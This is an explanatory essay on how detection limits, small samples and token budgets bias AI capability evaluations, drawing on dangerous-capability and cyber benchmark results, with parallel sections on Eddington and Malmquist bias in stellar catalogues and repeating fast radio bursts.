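The rule always gives too high a limit, and with only one or two attempts the limit exceeds 100%. After two failures it gives 150%, while the exact limit is 78%. The rule applies only when every attempt fails, and the 3 is specific to 95% confidence (99% requires 4.6). It is most useful for planning. To rule out a success probability above 1% at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row.

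Few evaluations make that many attempts at a task. In *Bank-World* (2026), several leading models attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times, and every model had between 5 and 11 tasks that it never fully passed. Zero passes in eight attempts is compatible with a success probability of up to 31%.

### When attempts are not independent

All these limits assume independent attempts. That is often reasonable for repeated attempts at one task with fixed settings, but not for attempts pooled across tasks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.74. For predicting performance on new problems, 495 attempts with that correlation give only about as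 much information as 125 independent ones. An error bar calculated as if all 495 were independent is about half as wide as it should be. If the question is how the model does on only these 99 problems, the same error bar is twice as wide as it should be, because it includes stable differences between problems as if they were chance. When every attempt fails, the evaluator cannot estimate the correlation, because the results do not vary.

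Hidden dependence can matter far more when evaluators multiply probabilities. They sometimes divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the model at the beginning of each. Each milestone takes less effort than the whole task, so the test can detect weaker skill. In a 2024 evaluation, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones in one such task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these results. If the milestones are independent, its method gives 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole task in one run is at most about 1 in 16,600.

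They also describe a case in which this would be badly wrong. Suppose a hidden condition, such as an early choice of strategy, decides whether the model passes every milestone or none. The chance of completing the task then equals the chance of passing one milestone. Forty failures are compatible with a chance of up to 8.8%, more than 1,400 times the earlier figure. Nobody could tell the two situations apart from the test results alone. Even the lower figure applies to a single run, and a deployed model may get many.

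### Error bars when every attempt fails

Evaluators who report error bars usually calculate them from the standard error,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share of successes. If no attempt succeeds, $\hat p$ is zero and so is the standard error. The report then gives a success rate of 0% with no uncertainty, whether the model failed three times or three thousand. The formula estimates the uncertainty from the variation in the results, and a list of failures has none.

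*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this happens in practice. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual error bars for large samples. Some models' error bars shrank to zero on a 20-question test of tool use and on a 15-question mathematics competition. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative, draws new samples at random from the observed results. It fails in the same way, because a sample drawn from a list of failures contains only failures.

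Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson score interval, which asks which true success probabilities are reasonably compatible with the observed share. With no successes, its 95% upper end is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

or 28% after ten failures. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, gives 31%. Both figures exceed the 26% in the table because these intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the one-sided limit puts the whole 5% at the top. In simulations, the Wilson interval contained the true value about as often as it should even for small tests, and the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. The usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and did worse with fewer.

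The other recommendation is a Bayesian interval, which combines the results with a prior, a description of how plausible each success probability was before testing. If all values were equally plausible, the one-sided 95% limit after ten failures is 24%. But Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that other priors that statisticians call uninformative can give much lower limits, some arbitrarily close to zero. After only ten failures, the choice of prior can matter more than the data. They sensibly recommend a prior based on real knowledge, but a developer who starts out confident that a model is harmless will get a low limit from very little testing, so readers need to see the prior.

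Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating an upper limit as a best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after the test had given about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the false positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using their best estimate of the rate put it at 5.3%. The upper limit seemed cautious, but it made a real illness look less likely. Similarly, an evaluator who uses an old model's upper limit as its score will underestimate how much its successor has improved.

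### What further attempts revealed

An upper limit shows how large an undetected ability could be, but not how often a score of zero hides one. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) provides some evidence from a coding agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small model. The agent made eight attempts to fix each of 128 reported problems in public software projects, and hidden tests checked the repairs. It solved 10 problems every time, 35 some of the time, and 83 never.

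Two modified versions of the agent also each attempted those 83 tasks four times. Together they succeeded in 10 of 664 attempts and solved 7 of the tasks. Nguyen does not attribute these successes to the modifications. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so the original agent would probably have solved a few of these tasks too with more attempts.

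The extra attempts provide much more information about the group than about any one task. If the success probability had been 10% on all 83 tasks, the modified agents should have solved about 47 of them. The average was closer to 1.5%. The probability also probably varied between tasks, since ten successes scattered at random over 83 tasks would fall on seven or fewer tasks less than 1% of the time. The agents had a weak ability on a few tasks that had previously scored zero, but 76 tasks remained unsolved after 16 attempts. For any one of those 76, the upper limit on the success probability is still 17%.

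A larger budget would hardly have helped here, though it can uncover abilities in other evaluations. The agent ran out of time in only 0.4% of its failed attempts, and in 93% it submitted a repair that the tests rejected. Greater skill did help. Nguyen tried a larger Gemma model on 26 of the study's tasks, and it solved 11, including all 5 that the small model solved.

However, the extra attempts also had a detection limit. Eight attempts reveal a 1% ability only 8% of the time. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used more attempts in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* and found more missed abilities. They examined a method for identifying mathematics problems that a very small model supposedly cannot learn to solve. The method discards any problem on which the model earned no reward for a correct answer during training, and it removed 218 problems. When the researchers later collected 128 answers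 to each, the model solved 116 of them at least once. A sample of that size reveals a 1% ability 72% of the time. The two studies are not directly comparable, because they used different models and tasks, and because the method in the second study discarded a problem if even one of five training runs produced no success.

### Low statistical power and selection bias

This problem can also be described as low statistical power, without the analogy to astronomy. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size, which here is $1-(1-p)^n$. Bjarnason and colleagues discuss the problem in these terms. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% within five, and they recommend calculating in advance how many attempts an evaluation needs. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study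 looked for side effects when it reports that a treatment had none.

For a single task, the objection is correct. Low power also does not bias an average score, as long as the average includes the failures. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each of many tasks, five attempts at each will give an average close to 10%, even though most individual tasks score zero.

The bias arises when someone calculates a figure from the successes alone. Suppose that an evaluator keeps only the tasks that a model solved at least once in $n$ attempts. If the true success probability is $p$ on every task, the average success rate on the tasks that remain is

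$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^n}$$

With five attempts per task, a listed task with a true success probability of 10% has a measured success rate of 24% on average, and one with a true probability of 1% has a measured rate of 20%, because a task is listed only if the model succeeds at least once. This inflation is due to luck and disappears if the model makes five new attempts at the same tasks. It therefore resembles Eddington bias, the effect of noise near a telescope's detection limit.

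Choosing the best of several agents has the same effect. Nguyen tested three sets of modified agents and picked the leader of each. The leaders beat the original agent by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 percentage points. On new tasks, two of them did slightly worse than the original, and the third beat it by 4.1 points. If five modified agents were all as good as the original, the top scorer would still beat it by 2.4 points on average, by chance.

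Malmquist bias depends on real differences, which remain however often the evaluator repeats the test. Nguyen's original agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts at the full set of 128 tasks, but in 56% of its attempts at the 45 tasks it solved at least once. Luck explains only part of that gap, because the agent is better at those 45 tasks. Its successful attempts took 45 seconds on average, compared with 75 seconds for all attempts. Timing only the successes would therefore underestimate the average time by 40%, however many successes were timed. Similarly, a more sensitive telescope did not correct the proportions of faint and luminous stars in the catalogue.

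Selection can also distort comparisons between easy and hard tasks. In an earlier study of why a model improves so slowly on certain problems, researchers found that gradients, the adjustments to the model that training derives from its correct answers, were less alike for hard problems than for easy ones. Chakma and colleagues repeated the comparison, and the similarity was 2.33 times as high for easy problems. But the hard problems had a median of only 8 correct answers to average over, compared with 65 for the easy ones, and averages over fewer answers are noisier. When they used 11 correct answers from every problem, the ratio fell to 1.54.

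This correction has the same drawback as a volume-limited sample. Only 28 of the 71 hard problems had 11 correct answers, and these were the easier ones. The comparison became fairer, but it no longer covered the problems the model solved least often.

Selection may even affect the measure of distance. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* generally bases a task's length on the people who completed it. People who gave up after many hours are left out of the average, so the hardest tasks probably take more effort than their listed times indicate.

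## How token budgets hide long tasks and bias trends

A model can fail every attempt at a task because each attempt runs out of tokens before it finishes, and more attempts with the same token budget may not help. The budget matters much more for some tasks than for others. Long tasks usually take more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first, much as a brightness limit removes the most distant stars first.

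Suppose ten tasks need different numbers of tokens, doubling from 0.5 million for the first to 256 million for the last. An older model can do only the first four, however large its budget. A newer model can do all ten, and it uses the same number of tokens as the older one on the first four.

| Token budget | Tasks the older model completes | Tasks the newer model completes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 3 | 3 |
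| 10 million | 4 | 5 |
| 50 million | 4 | 7 |
| 300 million | 4 | 10 |

An evaluator who gave each model 2.5 million tokens would find no difference between them, though the newer model would complete two and a half times as many tasks as the older one with 300 million. At the smaller budget, the evaluator would miss one of the four tasks the older model can complete and seven of the ten the newer model can, and so would underestimate the improvement between models as well as each model's score.

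The newer model's score rises by one task each time the budget doubles. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw roughly this pattern in real cybersecurity tests, where each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, March 2026). We would expect this if the token requirements of real tasks, like those of the invented ones, are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

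### Why long tasks run out of tokens first

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, compares the time a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any AI agent needed to solve it. The data cover 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. They roughly follow a power law,

$$T = c\,h^{b}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $h$ is the human time, $c$ is a constant and $b$ lies between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. With a budget $B$, even the cheapest successful run is too expensive for tasks longer than

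$$h_{\max} = \left(\frac{B}{c}\right)^{1/b}$$

This corresponds to the greatest distance at which a telescope can detect a star. If nothing else limited the agents, a token budget 20 times as large would let them finish tasks 20 to 70 times as long.

The constant is uncertain. AISI gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but these rise more steeply than the fitted power law. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend.

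The rise may be gentler in mathematics. *Project Euler* is a collection of problems that people solve by writing programs, and *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) puts the exponent at 0.644 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human solving time accounted for about 54% of the variation in token use. This analysis includes only problems that the model solved at least half the time, and AISI's plot also omits tasks that no agent solved. Among the longest tasks, the omitted ones probably need the most tokens, so both exponents may be too low.

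A token budget that is too small for one generation of models may be enough for the next. AISI's set of short cybersecurity tasks includes six that would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt under a limit of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

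### What larger budgets revealed

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI carried out the broadest test of this effect. It covered seven benchmarks and 12 Anthropic and OpenAI models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six of the models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five of the benchmarks. For the two cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused AISI's earlier results, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

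| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
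| HealthBench | Medicine | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Cybersecurity | 71 | not compared | 50 million | not compared |
| The Last Ones | Simulated attack on a company network | 1, in 32 steps | not compared | 100 million | not compared |

The baseline for the gains is the upper end of the usual budget. On the first five benchmarks, each model did five runs of every task under each of two conditions. In one, it received the same neutral acknowledgement after every answer. In the other, the software told it whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended early if a second model judged that the first was repeating itself. When a run became too long for the model to process at once, the model summarized the earlier part. In the cybersecurity runs, the model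 was always told when it had succeeded.

For the largest gains, the spread between models is almost as large as the average gain, so some models must have benefited far more than others. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the average gain there is about 1.4 problems. These problems are public, and some may have been in the newer models' training data.

Larger budgets also allow more guesses. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it was not. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The higher scores are realistic for work that can be checked along the way, such as a program that either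 runs or crashes, but less realistic for a question the user cannot answer.

### Which scores were still rising

A score that is still rising when the tokens run out is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measured the rise over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g = \frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y(B)$ is the score with the full budget, in percentage points, and $g$ is the gain that a tenfold increase in budget would bring if the score kept rising at the same rate. They treated a curve as still rising if $g$ was at least one point.

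By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the short cybersecurity tasks. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. Results were mixed on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, though no model levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam before the usual 64,000 tokens.

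The threshold for counting a curve as rising is low. With 71 cybersecurity tasks and five runs per task, two extra successes in the second half of the budget are enough. A low threshold may be right for avoiding missing a dangerous ability, but it is little help in estimating how much higher the score would go.

When models received feedback, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench ran out of tokens, compared with 14% on FrontierMath, 8% on Humanity's Last Exam and about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the other failed runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. A larger budget would not have helped those runs unless the researchers had also changed the rule that stopped them.

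The cybersecurity results show most clearly what a small budget can miss. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short tasks only when given between 10 and 50 million tokens. AISI's mid-2026 post repeats this figure, but probably from overlapping data, so it isn't independent confirmation. The Last Ones is a much longer exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, according to that post. AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

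AISI could still detect progress on this exercise with a smaller budget because it also counted the steps completed. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 of 32 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. In this earlier work, AISI estimated that an expert would need 14 hours, so the length of the exercise is only a rough estimate.

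### How the budget changes the trend

AISI tracks AI models' progress in cybersecurity with an 80% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon of the best models, when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI keeps this small budget so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that the results understate what the new ones can do.

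The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released in the year to mid-2026, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An increase of that size would, for example, shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

The horizon therefore grew sevenfold with 20 times as many tokens. Under the power law, it would have grown at least twentyfold if tokens had been the only obstacle, so many of the longer tasks must have been difficult for other reasons as well. The 14-hour estimate is also uncertain. In May 2026 the longest task in the set took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. AISI reported then that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later estimates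 use a statistical method that accounts for runs cut off by the limit, but they are still based on very few long tasks.

With this set of tasks, a small token budget hides abilities, while a large one lets the best models complete nearly everything. Harder tasks would solve the second problem, but they would need even more tokens.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, whereas the newer model in the invented example can do everything the older one can. A larger budget may steepen the average trend without improving every ability.

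Other groups use small fixed budgets too. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, gave models two million tokens per task and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. That budget is public, but McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of results on the benchmarks in their study and found that 42 gave no token limit. Readers of those results cannot tell whether two scores came from comparable tests, or whether a failed attempt had much chance of succeeding.

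### Efficiency among solved tasks

The closest match to Malmquist bias appears when evaluators measure how many tokens a model needs to solve a task. They can get this number only from successful runs, and better models succeed at harder tasks, which usually take more tokens.

In the invented example with a budget of 300 million tokens, the older model solves four tasks, using an average of 1.9 million tokens, and the newer one solves ten, using an average of 51 million. The newer model appears to be 27 times less efficient, although both use the same number of tokens on the tasks they share. Even if it needed half as many tokens on every task, its average would still be nearly 14 times as high. More runs would not fix this, because both averages are correct for the tasks they cover. The comparison fails because the newer model's average includes longer tasks, just as a star catalogue includes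 bright stars at greater distances than faint ones.

McFadyen and colleagues recognized this problem. Their main analysis gives every task its own baseline cost, which removes much of the bias, but it still includes tasks that only some models could solve. They therefore repeated the analysis with only the tasks that every model had solved in at least two runs, which is similar to using a volume-limited sample of stars.

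The table uses their results to show how many output tokens the newest model needed, as a percentage of the number the oldest needed. A figure below 100% means the newest model was more efficient.

| Benchmark | All tasks each model solved | Only tasks every model solved | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | 25% | 40% | 27 of 71 |
| TerminalBench | 67% | 61% | 50 of 86 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 78% | 71 of 100 |
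| HealthBench | 51% | 63% | 22 of 100 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 107% | 93% | 39 of 100 |
| FrontierMath | 68% | too few tasks | 4 of 12 |

If the main analysis still penalized newer models for solving harder tasks, they should look more efficient in the shared sample than in the main analysis. They do on TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, but the changes are small, and neither result for Humanity's Last Exam is statistically distinguishable from no improvement. On the other two benchmarks, the newest model's advantage shrinks, possibly because the shared tasks are easy and leave less room for savings. The newer models still look more efficient on the four benchmarks where the main analysis found a clear improvement, so the bias did not create that finding.

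The shared sample has the usual drawback of a volume-limited sample, in that it contains no information about the hardest tasks. The researchers could not repeat the analysis on FrontierMath because it had too few shared problems. Astronomers also choose their region by distance alone, whereas the shared sample depends on which tasks the models solved, so adding a weaker model would shrink it. A sample of all tasks below a certain human completion time would be closer to a volume-limited sample, provided every model could complete nearly all of them within the budget.

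Some selection also remains within each task. The researchers used the median number of tokens in successful runs, which excludes slow runs that would have succeeded after the limit. If older models have more of these slow runs, the limit makes them look more efficient than they are.

### When more tokens add little

Larger token budgets do not always reveal more capability. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two open models ten attempts at each of 119 cybersecurity problems. Extra tokens brought diminishing returns before either model reached one million. One model kept running out of tokens on the harder problems, but it often made no progress with the tokens it used. In 55% of its runs, it restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. The other model usually gave up long before the limit. The researchers had no doubled-budget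 results for that model on the harder problems, so the direct comparison there covers only the first model.

The exercise also shows why no single token budget is enough in general. When the researchers removed one programming tool, token use on the easier problems rose about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. The models mostly found ways around the missing tool, but its removal might have made a generous budget tight.

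The age of the models probably explains part of the difference from AISI's later results. AISI first posted about the exercise in July 2025, so the models tested in it date from then or earlier. AISI reports that leading models became able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size in cybersecurity tests from November 2025. Older models tended to level off as budgets grew, often because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake.

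Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve with extra compute only up to the most they used on any one task in training from models that keep improving beyond that point. Tillman regards the second kind as more recent and expects it to make evaluations of dangerous capabilities much harder. If that is right, an evaluator cannot set a safe token budget based on where the previous generation stopped improving.

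Larger budgets do not always help newer models either. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, set budgets in dollars instead of tokens and tested both attack and defence. On 31 questions about the records of a security incident, doubling the budget for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9. The runs also had a limit of 250 messages, which mattered more with the larger budget. The model reached it in 14 of 93 runs, compared with 8 of 93 with the smaller budget.

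On the attack problems, Kassianik and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored if its runs had stopped at $0.80. Continuing past that point added 18.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.3 for DeepSeek v4 Flash, but only 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which had already solved 91.5% of the problems and had little room to improve. On the defence questions, GPT-5.5 gained more than Opus 4.8, 6.9 points compared with 2.6. The same spending limit can therefore lower a model's score much more on one kind of work than on another.

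Two other results from this study look like failures to benefit from a larger budget but have different causes. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained nothing on the attack problems beyond $0.80 because its runs were limited to $0.75. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools, so a larger budget could not have revealed what it was able to do.

Even if longer runs don't raise a score, more runs might. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of solved tasks rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On HealthBench, where longer runs had added almost nothing, it rose from 50.1% to 78.4%.

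Part of the HealthBench increase is probably noise near the threshold, as in Eddington bias. An AI model graded the answers, and when McFadyen and colleagues checked its grades against those of two stronger models, it was much too generous on 17% of answers and much too harsh on 18%. They argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but a single generous grade among ten runs is enough for a task to count as solved. The grading on Humanity's Last Exam was far more reliable, with one wrong answer marked as correct out of 2,186.

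### Choosing a budget

Testing every model with a very large token budget would be expensive. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and at most $60. At that average, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

Irregular, AISI's partner in the March 2026 tests, proposes calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point to measure capability without overspending.

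Choosing the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can badly understate a model's abilities if the tasks differ greatly in length. In the invented example, that budget is one million tokens for the newer model. The model completes two tasks using 1.5 million tokens and fails eight using 8 million, an average of 4.75 million tokens per success. With a budget of 256 million, it completes all ten tasks but averages 51 million tokens per success. An evaluator who chose the smaller budget would therefore miss eight of the model's ten abilities. An evaluator who applied the same rule to the longest task alone would choose 256 million tokens, because the model fails that task with any smaller budget.

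## How a detection limit can make one population look like two

A detection limit distorts the average of a sample. It can also make one population look like two when astronomers combine objects selected in two different ways. Eddington examined this possibility for stars in 1914, and astronomers now face it with fast radio bursts.

### Giants and dwarfs

Astronomers of Eddington's time sorted stars by spectrum into lettered types, roughly from the hottest and bluest (B) to the coolest and reddest (M). Their results for type M were contradictory: it was the least luminous type among stars with measured parallaxes, but the most luminous after type B among stars chosen for their apparent brightness. Ejnar Hertzsprung and Henry Norris Russell proposed that type M contained two classes, giants and dwarfs, with few or no stars in between. Russell's diagram of stellar luminosities showed a gap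 of about 11 magnitudes between them, a factor of 25,000 in luminosity.

In *Stellar Movements* (1914), Eddington objected that the diagram did not prove this. Astronomers had mostly measured the distances of stars that looked bright or that moved quickly across the sky, which is a sign of nearness. This "double mode of selection" could make a single class look like two. Stars chosen for nearness would cluster around the true mean magnitude, and stars chosen for brightness would cluster around a more luminous one. By Eddington's formula, selection alone would produce a gap of $1.382\,\sigma^2$ between the two means, where $\sigma$ is the spread in magnitudes.

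To produce a gap of 11 magnitudes, selection would need a spread of 2.8 magnitudes. For the 6-magnitude gap among the yellower G stars, it would need 2.1. Russell had measured a spread of only 1.14 magnitudes, in Teerikorpi's conversion to the modern definition. With that spread, selection produces a gap of 1.8 magnitudes, a factor of five in luminosity. The diagram would not show two groups, because two equal bell curves merge into a single hump when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart, and these would be 1.6 standard deviations apart.

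Teerikorpi presents this calculation as Eddington's reason for rejecting the selection effect. Eddington was more cautious and called the evidence from luminosities "scarcely conclusive". Russell's figure was an average over all types, and the spread might have been larger among M stars. But selection did not explain why the red stars were the faintest type in one sample and among the most luminous in the other.

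Eddington therefore turned to other evidence. Astronomers can work out the densities of stars that orbit each other, and some red stars seemed extremely diffuse while others seemed compact. A theory of the time also predicted two classes, because it held that a contracting star first heats up and then cools, passing through each temperature once when it is large and once when it is small. Eddington thought the case for two classes very strong, but he kept the older view in the rest of the book because the new one upset the accepted order of stellar evolution. The classes turned out to be real, though astronomers later abandoned the theory of contraction.

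### Why a repeater needs two detections

A fast radio burst is a flash of radio waves that lasts about a millisecond and usually comes from another galaxy. Astronomers have known of these bursts since 2007 but still do not know what causes most of them. A similar burst came from a magnetar (a strongly magnetised neutron star) in the Milky Way, which suggests that magnetars cause at least some of them.

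Some sources burst repeatedly, but most have been seen to burst only once. A source that bursts again cannot have been destroyed the first time. A source that truly bursts only once might be, for example, a collision between two neutron stars.

CHIME, a radio telescope in British Columbia that scans the northern sky every day, found most known repeaters. To identify them, the CHIME team looks for bursts that share a position and a dispersion measure, the amount of ionised gas a burst has crossed on its way to Earth (Cook, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Discovery of 30 Repeating Fast Radio Burst Sources and Uniform Population Statistics*). The team then calculates the chance that unrelated sources happened to line up. Of 14 earlier candidates, three have since qualified as repeaters, and several others now look like chance alignments.

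A source therefore counts as a repeater only after a second detected burst. Suppose that there are 10,000 sources, that all of them repeat, and that a survey can expect to detect 0.1 bursts from each. If the bursts are independent, the chance of detecting $N$ bursts from a source follows the Poisson distribution,

$$P(N) = \frac{\lambda^N e^{-\lambda}}{N!}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

| Detected bursts | Probability | Sources |
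|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 9,048 |
| One | 9.0% | 905 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 47 |

Every source repeats, but 95% of the 952 sources the survey detects look like one-offs. When $\lambda$ is small, the share of detected sources that are detected more than once is about $\lambda/2$. With 0.05 expected bursts per source, that share would be 2.5%, close to what CHIME observes.

Real sources cannot all be as alike as those in the example, where only one or two of the 47 repeaters would produce a third detected burst. *Fast Radio Burst Population Constrained by Source-Count Growth and Burst Clustering* (2026) reports that 52 of 77 CHIME repeaters have at least three bursts, and 31 have at least five. If a single population produces both the frequent repeaters and the apparent one-offs, its burst rates must vary enormously. For bursts above a common brightness, Cook and colleagues estimate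 rates from about one in three hours to one in 500,000 hours. They extrapolated the slowest rates from fainter bursts.

### The share of sources seen to repeat

If all sources repeated at the same slow rate, the share seen to repeat would grow with observing time. In the invented survey, doubling that time would raise the share from 4.9% to 9.7%. If many sources never repeated, the share would rise while the survey found the true repeaters, then fall as it kept finding one-offs. *A Brief Review on the Statistical Properties of Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) describes a test that uses this difference. If the share peaked below 4%, that would count against every source being a repeater.

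*The true fraction of repeating fast radio bursts* (Yamasaki, Goto and colleagues, 2023) looked for such changes in 393 bursts that CHIME detected in the first half of 2019. The analysis corrected for CHIME observing some parts of the sky much longer than others. True one-offs should turn up at a constant rate, but the rate for apparent one-offs fell by about half after the first 500 hours of operation, as some sources burst again and were reclassified as repeaters. A simple population model implied, with 99% confidence, that more than half of all sources repeat, and the data were consistent with all of them repeating. By this estimate, the catalogue contained at least 200 repeaters, of which astronomers had identified 15.

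Later data make the decline look less secure. Cook and colleagues, using CHIME data up to September 2023, found that 2.4 ± 0.4% of sources had been seen to repeat, with no sign that this share was rising or falling. They expected a reanalysis like Yamasaki's to give a similarly high true fraction. But *Fast Radio Burst Population Constrained by Source-Count Growth and Burst Clustering* reports that between 300 and 44,000 hours of observing, the number of single-burst sources grew as observing time to the power 0.98 ± 0.02, so the detection rate fell by only about 10%. The two analyses may not have corrected for exposure in the same way, so the newer one does not directly refute the older.

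A single population could also produce a constant share of repeaters if slow repeaters are common enough. Suppose there are ten times as many sources for every tenfold drop in burst rate. A survey that runs ten times as long can detect second bursts from sources ten times slower, so it finds ten times as many repeaters. It also finds about ten times as many sources with one burst, so the share hardly changes.

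James (2023), in *Modelling repetition in zDM*, fitted a distribution of this kind to CHIME's first catalogue. His best estimate was 16 times as many sources for each tenfold drop in rate, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 100. The model fitted well if repeaters produced anywhere from 50% to 100% of the apparent one-offs. When Cook and colleagues repeated the fit with the larger catalogue, fractions below 50% fitted worse than before, but the range from 50% to 100% did not narrow.

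### Limits on burst rates

If repeaters and one-off sources were separate classes, there might also be a gap between their burst rates. Astronomers can measure the rate of a known repeater, but for a source with one detected burst they have only an upper limit. Cook and colleagues found that these upper limits fell entirely within the range of rates measured for repeaters, with no clear division between the two groups.

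This is weaker evidence for a single population than it may seem, because a source that will never burst again can have the same upper limit as a slow repeater. But CHIME has detected the first known repeater, FRB 20121102A, only once in more than five years, so without other telescopes astronomers would have classed it as a one-off.

Lin, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Fast Radio Bursts Repeat?*, obtained much tighter limits from ten unusually bright bursts. CHIME detected them far from the direction in which it is most sensitive, so they must have been about 500 times brighter than its usual detections and were probably about 20 times nearer. Despite its poor sensitivity in these directions, CHIME can observe them for hours every day. It observed the ten sources for a total of 35,580 hours without detecting a second burst of similar brightness from any of them. By the rule of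 three, the average interval between such bursts is at least 35,580/3, or about 11,900 hours, with 95% confidence.

The repeaters known at the time had an average rate of one burst every 5 hours, but a few very active sources dominate that average, and the median interval was 33 hours. The ten sources burst at least 360 times less often than even that median. This limit assumes that all ten have the same burst rate, and one of them accounts for almost 40% of the observing time, so some of the others could repeat more often. Lin and colleagues concluded that either burst rates span a very wide range or one-offs are a separate class. The slow repeaters that CHIME has since found make a wide range more plausible, but they do not rule out two classes.

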